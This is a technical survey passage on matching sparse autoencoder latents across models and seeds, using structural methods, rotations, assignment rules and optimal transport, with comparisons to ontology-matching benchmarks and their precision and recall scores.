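minimise over Γ: Σ L(Cᵢₖ, C′ⱼₗ) Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ

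Cᵢₖ is the distance between items i and k in the first inventory, and C′ⱼₗ is the distance between j and l in the second. L penalises a difference between the two distances, typically as half its square. Γᵢⱼ is the share of the total weight that pairs i with j. The rows and columns of Γ have fixed totals, so every item has to be assigned somewhere. A penalty counts only when Γ pairs i with j and also k with l. The formula never measures a distance from one inventory to the other, so the two spaces can have different axes and different numbers of dimensions. (Ordinary optimal transport, which *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* uses, needs a known cost for every pairing.)

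For example, suppose A has latents for stations, trains and recipes. The distances are 0.3 between stations and trains, 0.9 between stations and recipes, and 0.8 between trains and recipes. B has the same three latents at the same distances. The correct matching changes no distances, so its total squared difference is zero. Swapping stations and trains changes two distances by 0.1 each, for a total of 0.02. Swapping stations and recipes changes two distances by 0.5 each, for a total of 0.5. The method can therefore easily rule out the second mistake, but a little noise could make it miss the first.

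Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied the method to word embeddings, which are vectors that a program learns from the contexts in which words occur. The table shows how often the top translation from English was right. The middle column is for a rotation fitted on 5,000 known translations:

| Into | Wikipedia embeddings, no dictionary | Wikipedia embeddings, 5,000 known translations | Harder dataset, no dictionary |
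|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.2% | 37.6% |
| Italian | 78.9% | 76.3% | 49.2% |
| German | 71.9% | 73.6% | 46.5% |
| Russian | 45.1% | 51.7% | – |
| Finnish | – | – | 18.3% |

When the corpora were similar and the languages were related, matching words by distances alone worked about as well as using 5,000 known translations. But accuracy for Spanish fell by more than half on the harder dataset, where the distances between words were less alike in the two languages. Rescaling the two tables of distances to the same range was also essential on that dataset, since accuracy without it was only 12.5% for Spanish and 6.8% for Finnish. Distances between features could likewise be less alike in SAEs trained on different kinds of text, which would make the features harder to match.

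### How much structure can identify

*Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019) studied whether the correct matching stands out from the wrong ones. Roads and Love built vectors for everyday concepts from text, labelled photographs and labelled sound recordings. They scored each matching by the rank correlation between the similarities among concepts in one system and those among the matched concepts in the other. This is essentially the RSA score that Lan and colleagues used to check pairs they had already matched by activations.

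Roads and Love sampled up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy and measured how closely the structural score followed accuracy. For text and photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. More concepts help because each one has more relations that distinguish it from the rest.

On Roads and Love's scale, 1 means that no wrong matching scores higher than the correct one, and 0 means that all of them do. With 59 concepts, text and photographs scored 0.945, and adding the sound recordings raised this to 0.954. These figures are not matching accuracies, since Roads and Love did not search for the best matching. There are about 10⁸⁰ possible matchings of 59 concepts, so even a tiny share of them is an enormous number that could score higher than the correct one, and a search could end at one of these.

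Mistaken matches are likely to be between related concepts. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the structural score by 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts from different groups. Structure may therefore be better at finding the right group of latents than the exact match. The study also included only concepts present in every system, whereas many latents in one dictionary have no counterpart in another.

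### Which relations a dictionary offers

Latents have at least four kinds of relations that a structural matcher could use:

| Relation | Can it be compared across models? | Main sources of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between decoder directions | Yes, because each angle is measured within one model | Most directions are nearly perpendicular |
| Co-firing | Yes, as a correlation on similar kinds of text | Rare latents and the choice of corpus |
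| Containment of firing sets | Yes, as a share, and it has a direction | Absorption and the cut-off for firing |
| Causal links in circuits | Partly, because layers and effect sizes differ | The method used to estimate effects |

Retraining an SAE affects all four, because it changes which latents exist. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of latents in a Gemini SAE with 512 latents had a match in an SAE trained from another random seed, but only 54.5% did when the SAE had 32,768 latents. A relation can be compared only if the latents at both ends have matches. If each latent has a 54.5% chance of a match and the chances are independent, only about 30% of relations can be compared, even between SAEs trained on the same model.

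The share of latents that match across seeds also depends on the amount of training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts two latents from different seeds as a match if their decoder directions have a cosine above 0.9. For SAEs with 16,384 latents, the share with a match rose during training but was only 19.8% after 200 million activations. Groups of latents may be more stable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that latents which rarely reappear across seeds still lie in subspaces that reappear, so matching groups before individual latents might work better.

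Decoder angles agree only weakly between models, given the low RSA scores of matched latents. Co-firing and containment are easier to interpret, but they probably add little to direct correlation when both models can be run on the same text. When they can't be, co-firing still works, because each model's correlations can be computed on its own corpus.

Causal links are appealing evidence because they describe what the model computes, but they are easy to measure badly. A common shortcut uses gradients to predict how removing a component will change the output. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared these predictions with the measured effects in five small transformers trained to track nested brackets and found a negative correlation in three of them. In Pythia-70m the correlation was 0.05, but averaging the gradient along the path from the original activation to the altered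 one raised it to 0.98. These tests removed attention heads and whole blocks, so single latents may behave differently.

Even accurately measured effects may not match between models. When McCann used one bracket model to predict the importance of components in others with the same design, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

Few studies have matched latents by structure alone. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, did so in a synthetic experiment where the true features formed correlated blocks. They matched SAE latents to a small network's known directions by quadratic assignment, the one-to-one version of the Gromov–Wasserstein problem, then measured how well the two arrangements agreed. Because the matching maximizes structural agreement, a high score doesn't prove that individual pairs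 are right. The score is a fairer basis for comparing two SAE designs, since both benefit equally from the matching. No published study appears to have run similarity flooding or Gromov–Wasserstein matching on the dictionaries of two language models.

### Rotations fitted on known pairs

If a few matches are known, they can serve as anchors for finding the rest. Let the columns of X be the vectors of A's anchors, and the corresponding columns of Y be the vectors of their partners in B. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation or reflection P that minimises ‖X − PY‖². The solution is P = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XYᵀ. Applying P to B's other vectors makes them directly comparable with A's. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used this for large vocabularies, matching up to 20,000 words by distances and then fitting a rotation to map the others.

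Anchors can be words, positions in a shared text or pairs of latents. McCann used the activations of two models on the same text as anchors. An SAE trained on one Pythia-70m model reconstructed the activations of another, trained from a different seed, worse than predicting their average every time. With a rotation fitted on a single batch of activations, the SAE explained a share of the variance within 0.025 of what it explained on its own model.

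McCann also reports that the rotations look uniformly random, but that the two models' decoder directions matched with an average cosine above 0.9 before any rotation. These claims are hard to reconcile, because in 512 dimensions the best of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.2 with a given direction. SAEs that started from the same random weights and changed little in training could produce such high cosines, for example. The reconstruction test is better evidence because it doesn't depend on those cosines.

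Other work also suggests that a model's original axes correspond only weakly to those of another model. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports an average alignment score of 0.27 between the axes of different models, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was positive for all 12 pairs of models, but it is too small to help much in matching latents.

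Results conflict on where in a model a rotation works. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fits one rotation between models trained on different languages. For English and French, the nearest neighbour was correct 98% of the time at layer 8, and the middle layers did best. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) tests five models from four organizations and reports retrieval accuracy of 91 to 93% at the final layer, but the method failed in the middle layers and on mathematical notation.

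High retrieval accuracy also doesn't guarantee that individual latents will align. In the cross-lingual study, the remaining error was concentrated outside the directions along which activations vary most. Rare latents may well lie outside those directions too, since they contribute little to the total variance.

Using latents as anchors requires many matched pairs. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, 500 anchor pairs span a subspace of at most 500 dimensions and determine the rotation only within that subspace. The rest of the rotation is arbitrary, so latents outside the subspace can't be matched this way. Wrong pairs also skew the rotation for every other latent.

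### Where structure fails

Structure can't distinguish latents whose relations are the same. In the flooding example, all four pairings of stations and airports with latents 2 and 3 would get the same score without the timetable latent. Angles have the same problem. The small SAE described earlier had three decoder directions 120 degrees apart, so all six ways of matching it to a copy of itself preserve every angle. In real dictionaries, latents for the months or for single digits might be nearly as hard to tell apart.

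Errors can also spread from wrong starting pairs. Suppose a misleading description gives station–3 a starting score of 1 in the flooding example, while the other connected pairs start at 0.1. Under the basic rule, the effect of the starting scores fades, and station–2 still scores higher than station–3, at 0.61 to 0.20. But Melnik and colleagues preferred a version that adds the starting scores again in every round, because it converges faster. With that version, station–3 scores higher, at 0.51 to 0.27. A one-to-one rule then pairs the airport latent with latent 2, so one bad description causes two wrong matches.

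If B splits stations into separate latents for railway and metro stations, the two graphs no longer have the same shape. The fixed totals in Gromov–Wasserstein matching also mean that a latent must be matched even if it exists in only one model. *A Unified Dual Method for Matching Problems* (2026) includes an "unbalanced" version that relaxes these totals, and adds direct evidence, such as colour, to the distances. The method was developed for tasks such as matching 3D scans, but activation correlations could replace colour when matching latents.

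Computation and memory also limit both methods. For two dictionaries of 16,384 latents, each Gromov–Wasserstein step takes about 9 trillion multiplications, even with the usual shortcut. A modern GPU can do this, but the problem has many local optima, so a single run may not find the best matching. For a dictionary of 34 million latents, the table of distances alone would need more than 4 petabytes. The pair graph in similarity flooding also grows quickly. With 16,384 latents in each dictionary and ten outgoing edges of one type per latent, it has 27 billion edges. Keeping only 20 candidates per latent would reduce the number of pairs from 268 million to about 328,000, but the candidates would have to come from another method.

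OAEI's pharmacogenomics track gives reason for caution about relying on neighbours. Its entities are records that link components such as drugs and genetic factors. The records usually have no labels, so a matcher has to identify them by their components. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues list five possible relations between records: equivalent, broader, narrower, close and related.

No system produced a usable alignment in 2025, according to OAEI (2025). Three systems crashed. LogMap matched some drugs and genetic factors but none of the records. It matched records when the organizers added labels, but changing the records' neighbours did not change its answers. Matcha ran out of memory on the full tasks. It could match unlabelled records in samples containing only two records. Removing one of the two edges between a record and its components left it with no matches, but it still found matches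 when both were removed.

LogMap ignored the neighbours and Matcha couldn't process the full data, so these failures don't prove that the neighbours contain too little information. They suggest that good results on labelled ontologies, such as LogMap's on anatomy, are weak evidence of how well a matcher would do on latents without reliable descriptions.

### Finding pairs and checking them

Relations between features are probably more useful for checking proposed pairs than for finding them. Finding pairs requires searching through far too many possible matchings to try them all, while checking starts from one list. Checking 16,384 proposed pairs takes a single comparison of about 134 million distances in one model with the corresponding distances in the other.

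The check can also test a single pair. Suppose A's railway latent has cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 with A's latents for trains, tickets and recipes. If the proposed partner in B has cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 with the partners of those three, the match is plausible. If it has cosines of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, either this match or at least one of the other three is wrong. Using hundreds of trusted pairs would make the check less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

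The check should use a relation that was not used to find the pairs. If a latent in one model has nearly identical activations to its match in the other, their co-firing with other matched latents will agree almost automatically. Decoder angles and the effects of ablation are more independent tests of pairs found by activations. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trains separate SAEs on an image encoder and compares how removing a latent from each changes the encoder's output. It could not establish whether latents that pass this test also keep the same name, because the available object labels covered too few of them.

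## From similarity scores to a list of correspondences

Methods based on correlations, overlap counts, descriptions or structure all produce a table of scores, with a row for each of A's latents and a column for each of B's. A matcher still needs a rule for turning this table into a list of correspondences. Different rules can produce different lists from the same table, and some rules can't produce the correct one.

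### Five rules, five answers

Suppose A has latents for stations, trains and airports, B has three latents of unknown meaning, and the scores are:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Train | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Airport | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Five common rules return five different alignments:

| Rule | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
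| Threshold | Every pair that scores at least 0.6 | station–1, station–2, train–1 |
| Best partner | The highest-scoring partner of each of A's latents | station–1, train–1, airport–2 |
| Mutual best | Pairs in which each latent is the other's best partner | station–1 |
| Hungarian assignment | The one-to-one pairs with the highest total score | station–2, train–1, airport–3 |
| Stable matching | One-to-one pairs such that no two latents score higher with each other than with their own partners | station–1, airport–2, train–3 |

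Repeatedly matching the two latents with the highest score in the table, then deleting their row and column, produces the stable matching. Hungarian assignment does not match the top pair, station–1, because pairing the train latent with latent 1 instead allows a total score of 1.70, compared with 1.25 for the stable matching.

When the dictionaries are the same size, both of these rules pair every latent, however poor the match. The stable matching, for example, includes train–3, which has a score of 0.15. Both rules therefore also need a threshold afterwards. With a threshold of 0.6, Hungarian assignment keeps station–2 and train–1, and stable matching keeps only station–1.

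The scores alone don't show which answer is right. If latent 1 stands for trains and latent 2 for stations, Hungarian assignment matches both correctly. But if latent 1 stands for rail travel in general, station–1 and train–1 are both correct as "less general than" correspondences, and no one-to-one rule can return both.

### How much the rule matters

The selection rule mattered a lot on one ontology task. *Open Ontologies* (Rovai, 2026) describes a matcher that scores each pair of classes by a weighted sum of six signals, including the similarity of their names and the overlap of their properties, parents and instances. The matcher then keeps only the top target for each source class and the top source for each target class. Rovai calls this stable matching, although the description sounds closer to mutual-best matching.

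The matcher reached an F-score of 0.832 on the anatomy ontologies. Five sets of weights gave scores from 0.830 to 0.834, but without the one-to-one rule the score fell to 0.728. The rule raised precision from 0.71 to 0.96 and lowered recall by only about one point.

However, the weights made no difference to most pairs of anatomy classes, which share no structural evidence and so were scored only on their names. The threshold mattered about as much as the matching rule, since lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 reduced the F-score from 0.831 to 0.717. Rovai attributes the whole improvement over an early version, which scored 0.182, to the matching rule, but that version also had a looser name filter and did not penalize pairs supported only by their names. Rovai measured these scores against the public reference alignment, and they are not official OAEI results. The same method scored only 0.438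 on the conference ontologies.

For latents, the rule made much less difference in an experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They ran Hungarian assignment twice, once on the cosines between encoder rows and once on the cosines between decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

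With Hungarian assignment, only 42% of latents were shared. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same figure, because Hungarian assignment had already paired most latents with their nearest neighbours. The one-to-one rule therefore doesn't explain the missing matches. The rule probably matters more for anatomy ontologies, because many classes have similar names and so share the same best match.

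The share of matched latents fell with dictionary size and rose with training time. It was 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of latents active. Even with nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for identifying the text on which the latent fires. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. Leaving such a latent unmatched is correct for these two SAEs, but it is not evidence of a difference between models, because both SAEs were trained on the same model.

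A cut-off of 0.7 can be much stricter for one similarity score than for another. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five small SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. About 1% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, while 29 to 31% had one with a co-activation score that high. A matcher therefore needs a separate threshold for each kind of score, preferably based on shuffled data and on comparisons between two SAEs for the same model.

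### Matching across layers

Assignment can also match latents across the layers of one model. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduced SAE Match, which pairs the latents of SAEs on different layers of Gemma 2 without running any text through the model. It chooses the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total squared distance between the latents' weights. Every pairing uses each latent exactly once, so the squared lengths of the weight vectors add the same amount to the total whichever pairing is chosen. Minimising the total squared distance is therefore the same as maximising the sum of the dot products.

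In these SAEs, a latent fires only when its score exceeds its own threshold θ. The thresholds grow from layer to layer along with the model's activations, so SAE Match divides each encoder row by θ and multiplies each decoder direction by θ. For example, a latent with a threshold of 2, an activation of 6 and a decoder direction of (1, 0) becomes one with a threshold of 1, an activation of 3 and a decoder vector of (2, 0). Both versions add (6, 0) to the reconstruction, but the new decoder vector also reflects the scale of the latent's activations.

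Balagansky and colleagues had a language model compare the published descriptions of matched latents. Their rescaling step, folding, increased the number of pairs rated as having the same meaning. However, there were almost no such pairs in the early layers, and the number began to rise only after the tenth layer. Poor descriptions may explain part of this, because matched latents in early layers still fired together some of the time.

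The positive results may also depend on how the SAEs were trained. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in this collection started from the same random seed. The shared seed did not keep the latents in the same order, since pairing them by index gave large errors, but it could still have made their weights more alike. SAEs from two different models would not normally have this advantage.

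### Why one-to-one is often the wrong form

Splitting and absorption both produce correspondences that a one-to-one alignment can't express. With splitting, as in the station example, the alignment has to leave out one of the narrower latents.

Absorption causes a less obvious problem. Suppose A and B each have one latent for words beginning with S and another for the word "short". Both of A's latents fire on "short", but because of absorption, only the "short" latent does in B. B's "short" latent then corresponds fully to A's "short" latent and partly to A's S-word latent, while A's S-word latent corresponds to both of B's latents. A one-to-one alignment would probably pair the two S-word latents and the two "short" latents, which looks right but hides the fact that B's S-word latent doesn't fire on "short".

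In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues question whether there is a correct set of units to match. They matched latents between dictionaries of different sizes by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors and, according to Suvorikova and colleagues' summary, found no canonical set. A second SAE, called a meta-SAE, can also break a latent into more specific parts.

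If no dictionary size is the right one, the form of the correct alignment depends on the sizes chosen for the two dictionaries. Equal sizes make a one-to-one alignment possible but not necessarily correct, because two dictionaries with 16,384 latents each may still divide up the subject of transport differently.

### Relations beyond equivalence

Ontology matching has the same problem wherever two inventories divide a domain differently. In 2025, OAEI added a track with five possible relations: equivalent, broader, narrower, overlapping and disjoint. One of its tasks links GPC and UNSPSC, two standards for classifying products. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report the following reference pairs:

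| Relation | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 255 | 1.3% |
| One class broader than the other | 1,627 | 8.3% |
| Overlapping | 17,738 | 90.4% |

A perfect matcher for equivalences would find only 1.3% of these pairs. The best system had an F-score of 0.56% on this task and scored only 9% on a measure that gives partial credit for related classes.

To propose a relation between two latents, it is enough to measure what share of each one's firings fall inside the other's. If the share is at least 90% for both, the latents are roughly equivalent. If only one latent reaches 90%, the other is broader, as with the station and railway latents. If neither does but their shared firings far exceed chance, the latents overlap, as with a latent for places in London and one for railway stations. The 90% cut-off is arbitrary, and the scheme is an analogy that would need testing on real latents.

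Matching latents in pairs, even with the right relation, may miss how several fit together. OAEI's *Complex track* (2026) covers correspondences that combine entities with logical operators. For example, "accepted paper" in one conference ontology may be equivalent to "paper with a decision of acceptance" in another. About half of the reference correspondences in the track's main conference dataset, and all 15,627 in its biomedical dataset, link one entity to several. Matchers are not good at finding these. In 2025, Matcha was the only system to attempt that conference dataset, and it got no complex correspondence right.

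The simplest complex correspondence for latents matches one latent to a union of others. In the station example, B's railway and metro latents have Jaccard scores of 0.55 and 0.37 with A's station latent. If the two never fire together, their union fires on 1,000 positions, and the station latent fires on 950 of these. The union's Jaccard score is 950/1,050, or 0.90. "Station = railway or metro" describes these dictionaries much better than either pair alone.

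Finding such unions is harder than checking them. With 16,384 latents in B, there are 134 million possible pairs to consider for each of A's latents, and many more groups of three. It would help to consider only latents that fire mostly where A's latent fires. Adding latents to a group can also raise its score by chance. If a rare latent fires three times, twice on stations that the group had missed, adding it raises the Jaccard score even if the overlap is a coincidence. A matcher should therefore choose the group on one set of documents and score it on another.

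### Optimal transport as a graded answer

Instead of accepting or rejecting each pair, a matcher can divide each latent among several partners. Suvorikova and colleagues do this with optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. The quantity here is energy. A latent's energy is the average of its squared activation, and its weight is its share of the dictionary's total. Let aⱼ be the weights in the first dictionary, bₖ the weights in the second and ρⱼₖ the co-activation. The method solves:

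minimise over P: Σ cⱼₖPⱼₖ + ε × KL(P ‖ ab)

where cⱼₖ = 2(1 − ρⱼₖ)

Pⱼₖ is the amount of weight moved from latent j to latent k, and the table P is the transport plan. Its rows must add up to aⱼ and its columns to bₖ, so the plan has to use all the weight on both sides. The cost of moving weight is low between latents that fire together. The last term measures how far P is from a plan that spreads each latent's weight over all partners in proportion to the partners' weights. A larger ε therefore gives a more spread-out plan, but one that is easier to compute and less sensitive to small changes in the costs.

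In the simplest model of splitting, the left side has one station latent with all the weight, and the right side has a railway latent with 60% and a metro latent with 40%. The plan sends 60% of the station latent's weight to the railway latent and 40% to the metro latent. This is correct, but no other plan is possible with only one latent on the left.

The absorption model is a better test. Suppose A's latent for S-words has an energy of 100, of which 20 comes from the word "short", and A's "short" latent has an energy of 20. B's general latent has the remaining 80. B's "short" latent makes both contributions, so it has an energy of 40. As ε approaches zero, the plan becomes:

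| | B: S-words except "short" | B: "short" |
|---|---|---|
| A: S-words | 80 | 20 |
| A: "short" | 0 | 20 |

The general latent sends 20% of its weight to B's "short" latent, exactly the share that B's latent absorbed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for any absorbed share, if the two activations are proportional wherever both latents fire. The proof covers only these four latents, and a full dictionary has thousands of others that could take some of the same weight.

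### What the transport plan shows in trained dictionaries

The experiments compare SAEs trained from different seeds on the same model, so they show how the plan works but not how well it matches features across different models. The method could in principle be used across models too, since co-activation can be measured on aligned text.

In TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories, two SAEs each had a latent whose top tokens include "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, with ε = 0.10, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight.

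The second latent must have had 1.8 times as much weight as the first, so the first could have supplied at most 55.5% of it. This doesn't show that the first latent is narrower, because weight depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as how often. If two latents fire on the same tokens but one fires twice as strongly, it has four times the energy. The plan could then show 100% in one direction and at most 25% in the other, even though the latents stand for the same thing. Counting shared firings is a better way to test whether one latent is broader or narrower than the other.

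The fractions also depend on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether 120 of them differed between stories about families and stories about animals, and 91 differed significantly after correction for the number of tests. In larger models, between 55 and 73 of 120 differed significantly. Confidence intervals can be unreliable when rare documents have a large effect. In a simulation where 0.5% of documents had such an effect, 95% intervals based on 64 documents contained the true values only 27.5% of the time.

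Matching a dictionary to itself shows how much ε matters. Every latent should send all of its weight to itself, but the actual shares were much lower:

| SAEs trained on | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 100% | 69% |
| TinyStories-33M | 73–76% | 36–37% |
| GPT-2 small | 77–81% | 30–34% |
| Pythia-160M | 28–29% | 15% |

In Pythia-160M, even a perfect match would appear spread over many partners at ε = 0.10. A fraction of 30% between two dictionaries could be close to the best possible result or a poor one, so anyone using the method should report the result of matching a dictionary with itself as a ceiling.

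Another drawback of weighting by energy is that a score for the whole dictionary can be uninformative about most of its latents. In GPT-2 small, about half the energy came from only 6 to 11 latents out of thousands, and such latents often fire on punctuation and function words. In the three larger models, the weakest latents held about 10% of the energy but accounted for 28 to 40% of the total transport cost. Giving every latent the same weight avoids this problem, but then noise in a rare latent counts as much as a disagreement about a common one.

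*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* uses optimal transport to compute the scores themselves. It represents each latent by the model activations on which it fires, weighted by how strongly it fires, and projects these weighted collections into a common space. The distance between two latents is the optimal transport distance between their collections, and the method selects the nearest latent as the match. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport to turn scores into an alignment, so the two methods could be combined.

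### Logical repair

Some wrong correspondences are easier to detect together than one by one. Suppose that in one ontology no station is a vehicle, and in another every depot is a facility. If a matcher returns "station = depot" and "vehicle = facility", then every station must be a vehicle, which contradicts the first ontology unless the class of stations is empty. A repair program finds such contradictions and removes a correspondence, for example the one with the lowest confidence.

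OAEI uses a reasoning program to check alignments for this kind of error. Only four of the 11 systems on the 2025 anatomy task, all versions of LogMap, produced a coherent alignment. On the conference ontologies, Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues counted no consistency violations for LogMap, 115 for Matcha and 136 for Agent-OM. Coherent alignments aren't always the most accurate, though, since Matcha's incoherent alignment had the highest F-score on anatomy.

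Latents have no axioms, but their firing patterns allow a softer consistency check. Suppose a matcher marks A's "station" latent as equivalent to both "railway station" and "metro station" in B. B's two latents should then be equivalent to each other, but they almost never fire together. The best repair is to keep both pairs and change each relation to "more general than". Similarly, if A's railway latent fires only when A's station latent does, their partners in B should usually follow the same pattern. Absorption creates real exceptions, so matches that fail the check should be examined rather than automatically removed. Applying ontology repair to latents is an analogy, with no experimental evidence so far.

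### Asking a person or a language model

A matcher can refer the pairs that remain uncertain to an expert. Because experts are expensive, Lushnei and colleagues tested language models in this role. LogMap selects the uncertain pairs, and the language model receives the two names, their synonyms and a parent class for each, then outputs whether the names mean the same thing.

On the anatomy task, LogMap classified 259 pairs as uncertain, and 165 of them were correct. On its own, it accepted all 259. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 95% of the correct pairs and rejected 74% of the wrong ones. Adding these two rates and subtracting 1 gives Youden's index, which is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Gemini's index was 0.70 on anatomy and averaged 0.55 over nine tasks, compared with 0.09 for LogMap's own decisions.

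The effect on the final alignments was smaller because most pairs never reached the language model. The average F-score rose from 0.737 to 0.749, because precision rose four points while recall fell about one. On one large medical task, the model accepted only 48% of the correct pairs and the F-score fell. To check whether the model had memorised the answers, the researchers asked about pairs using only their identifiers, and it did little better than chance.

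OAEI's interactive track measures how accurate such a judge has to be. It simulates a user who answers from the reference alignment but makes random errors at a set rate. The F-scores in 2025 were:

| System and task | No questions | 0% errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN, anatomy | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.909 | 0.887 | 0.865 |
| LogMap, anatomy | 0.880 | 0.912 | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.873 |
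| ALIN, conference | 0.665 | 0.790 | 0.708 | 0.635 | 0.574 |
| LogMap, conference | 0.686 | 0.723 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.680 |

Asking questions stopped helping LogMap when around 20% of the answers were wrong. ALIN relies more on the answers, and on anatomy a 10% error rate already made its results slightly worse than if it had asked nothing. Lushnei and colleagues found that their language model performed about as well as a simulated user with a 20% error rate. In their tests, LogMap still benefited from a user with a 30% error rate. This higher tolerance may come from the questions, since their version of LogMap asked about 259 anatomy pairs, compared with 1,164 in the OAEI test.

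A judge's errors matter more when most of the candidate pairs are wrong. In the OAEI anatomy test, only about a quarter of the pairs were correct, so at an error rate of 10%, only 75% of the "yes" answers to LogMap were right. If only 1 in 100 candidate pairs of latents were correct, a "yes" from a judge with the same error rate would be right 8% of the time. For latents, it would make sense to use activations to shortlist pairs first, then show the judge passages where only one of the two latents fires.

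## Precision, recall and reference alignments in ontology matching

A matcher's score depends on the reference alignment and the scoring rule as well as on the matcher. The 2025 anatomy results show how the usual scores are related, because OAEI published enough figures to recalculate them.

### The anatomy scores step by step

Matcha, the best system on the 2025 anatomy task, returned 1,485 pairs of mouse and human classes with a precision of 0.951, according to Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues. About 1,412 of its pairs were therefore right. The reference alignment contains 1,516 pairs, as Dragisic, Ivanova and colleagues (2017), in *Experiences from the anatomy track in the ontology alignment evaluation initiative*, report. The other scores follow from these numbers:

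Recall = 1,412 / 1,516 = 0.931

F1 = 2 × 0.951 × 0.931 / (0.951 + 0.931) = 0.941

F1 is the usual F-score, with equal weight on precision and recall. Matcha returned 73 wrong pairs and missed 104 right ones.

Many of the right pairs have identical names, so OAEI also reports recall+, which leaves these pairs out. Only the 573 pairs that string equality misses count, and Matcha's recall+ of 0.82 means that it found about 470 of them. It must therefore have found almost every pair with identical names, and nearly all of its 104 misses were pairs with different names. (Dragisic and colleagues count 946 pairs with identical names, which would leave 570.)

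Two systems with the same F1 can differ greatly in recall+:

| Matcher | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.820 |
| Agent-OM | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.698 |
| LogMap-Bio | 0.885 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.766 |
| LogMapLt | 0.962 | 0.728 | 0.828 | 0.288 |
| DRAL-OA | 0.830 | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.560 |
| String equality | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 | 0 |

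DRAL-OA found almost twice as many of the harder pairs as LogMapLt, but also returned many more wrong ones. DRAL-OA may be more useful to someone who already has the easy pairs from string equality.

Scores on the anatomy task are high partly because many of the pairs are easy to match, which OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) attributes to curators who harmonized the two ontologies by hand. On the conference task, which covers all 21 pairings of seven ontologies about organizing conferences, the best F1 in 2025 was only 0.65. Names are less useful for matching there, and the task also includes properties, which two of the seven systems don't match.

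The 2026 campaign repeats the anatomy task. OAEI announced preliminary results on September 25 without scores, so the 2025 results appear to be the latest full set. OAEI's *2026 Campaign* (2026) doesn't list the main conference task, though it still lists a version with translated ontologies.

### Weighting precision against recall

Some users mind wrong pairs more than missing ones, and others the reverse. The general F-measure has a weight β for this:

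F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is F1. F2 gives more weight to recall, and F0.5 gives more weight to precision. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report all three for the conference task:

| Matcher | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| LogMap | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
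| LSMatch | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Edit distance | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| String equality | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

ALIN has the best F1 and F2 of all the systems, but its F0.5 is lower than that of either string-matching baseline. If a program will merge two databases with no human check, F0.5 is probably the better guide, and ALIN would be a poor choice. If an expert will review every pair, F2 makes more sense, because deleting a wrong pair is easier than finding a missing one.

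Published weights are worth checking against the formulas that use them. The anatomy track once had separate tasks that emphasized precision and recall. Dragisic and colleagues give a weight of 5 for the precision task and 0.2 for the recall task, but a higher weight favours recall in their formula, so they seem to have swapped the two numbers.

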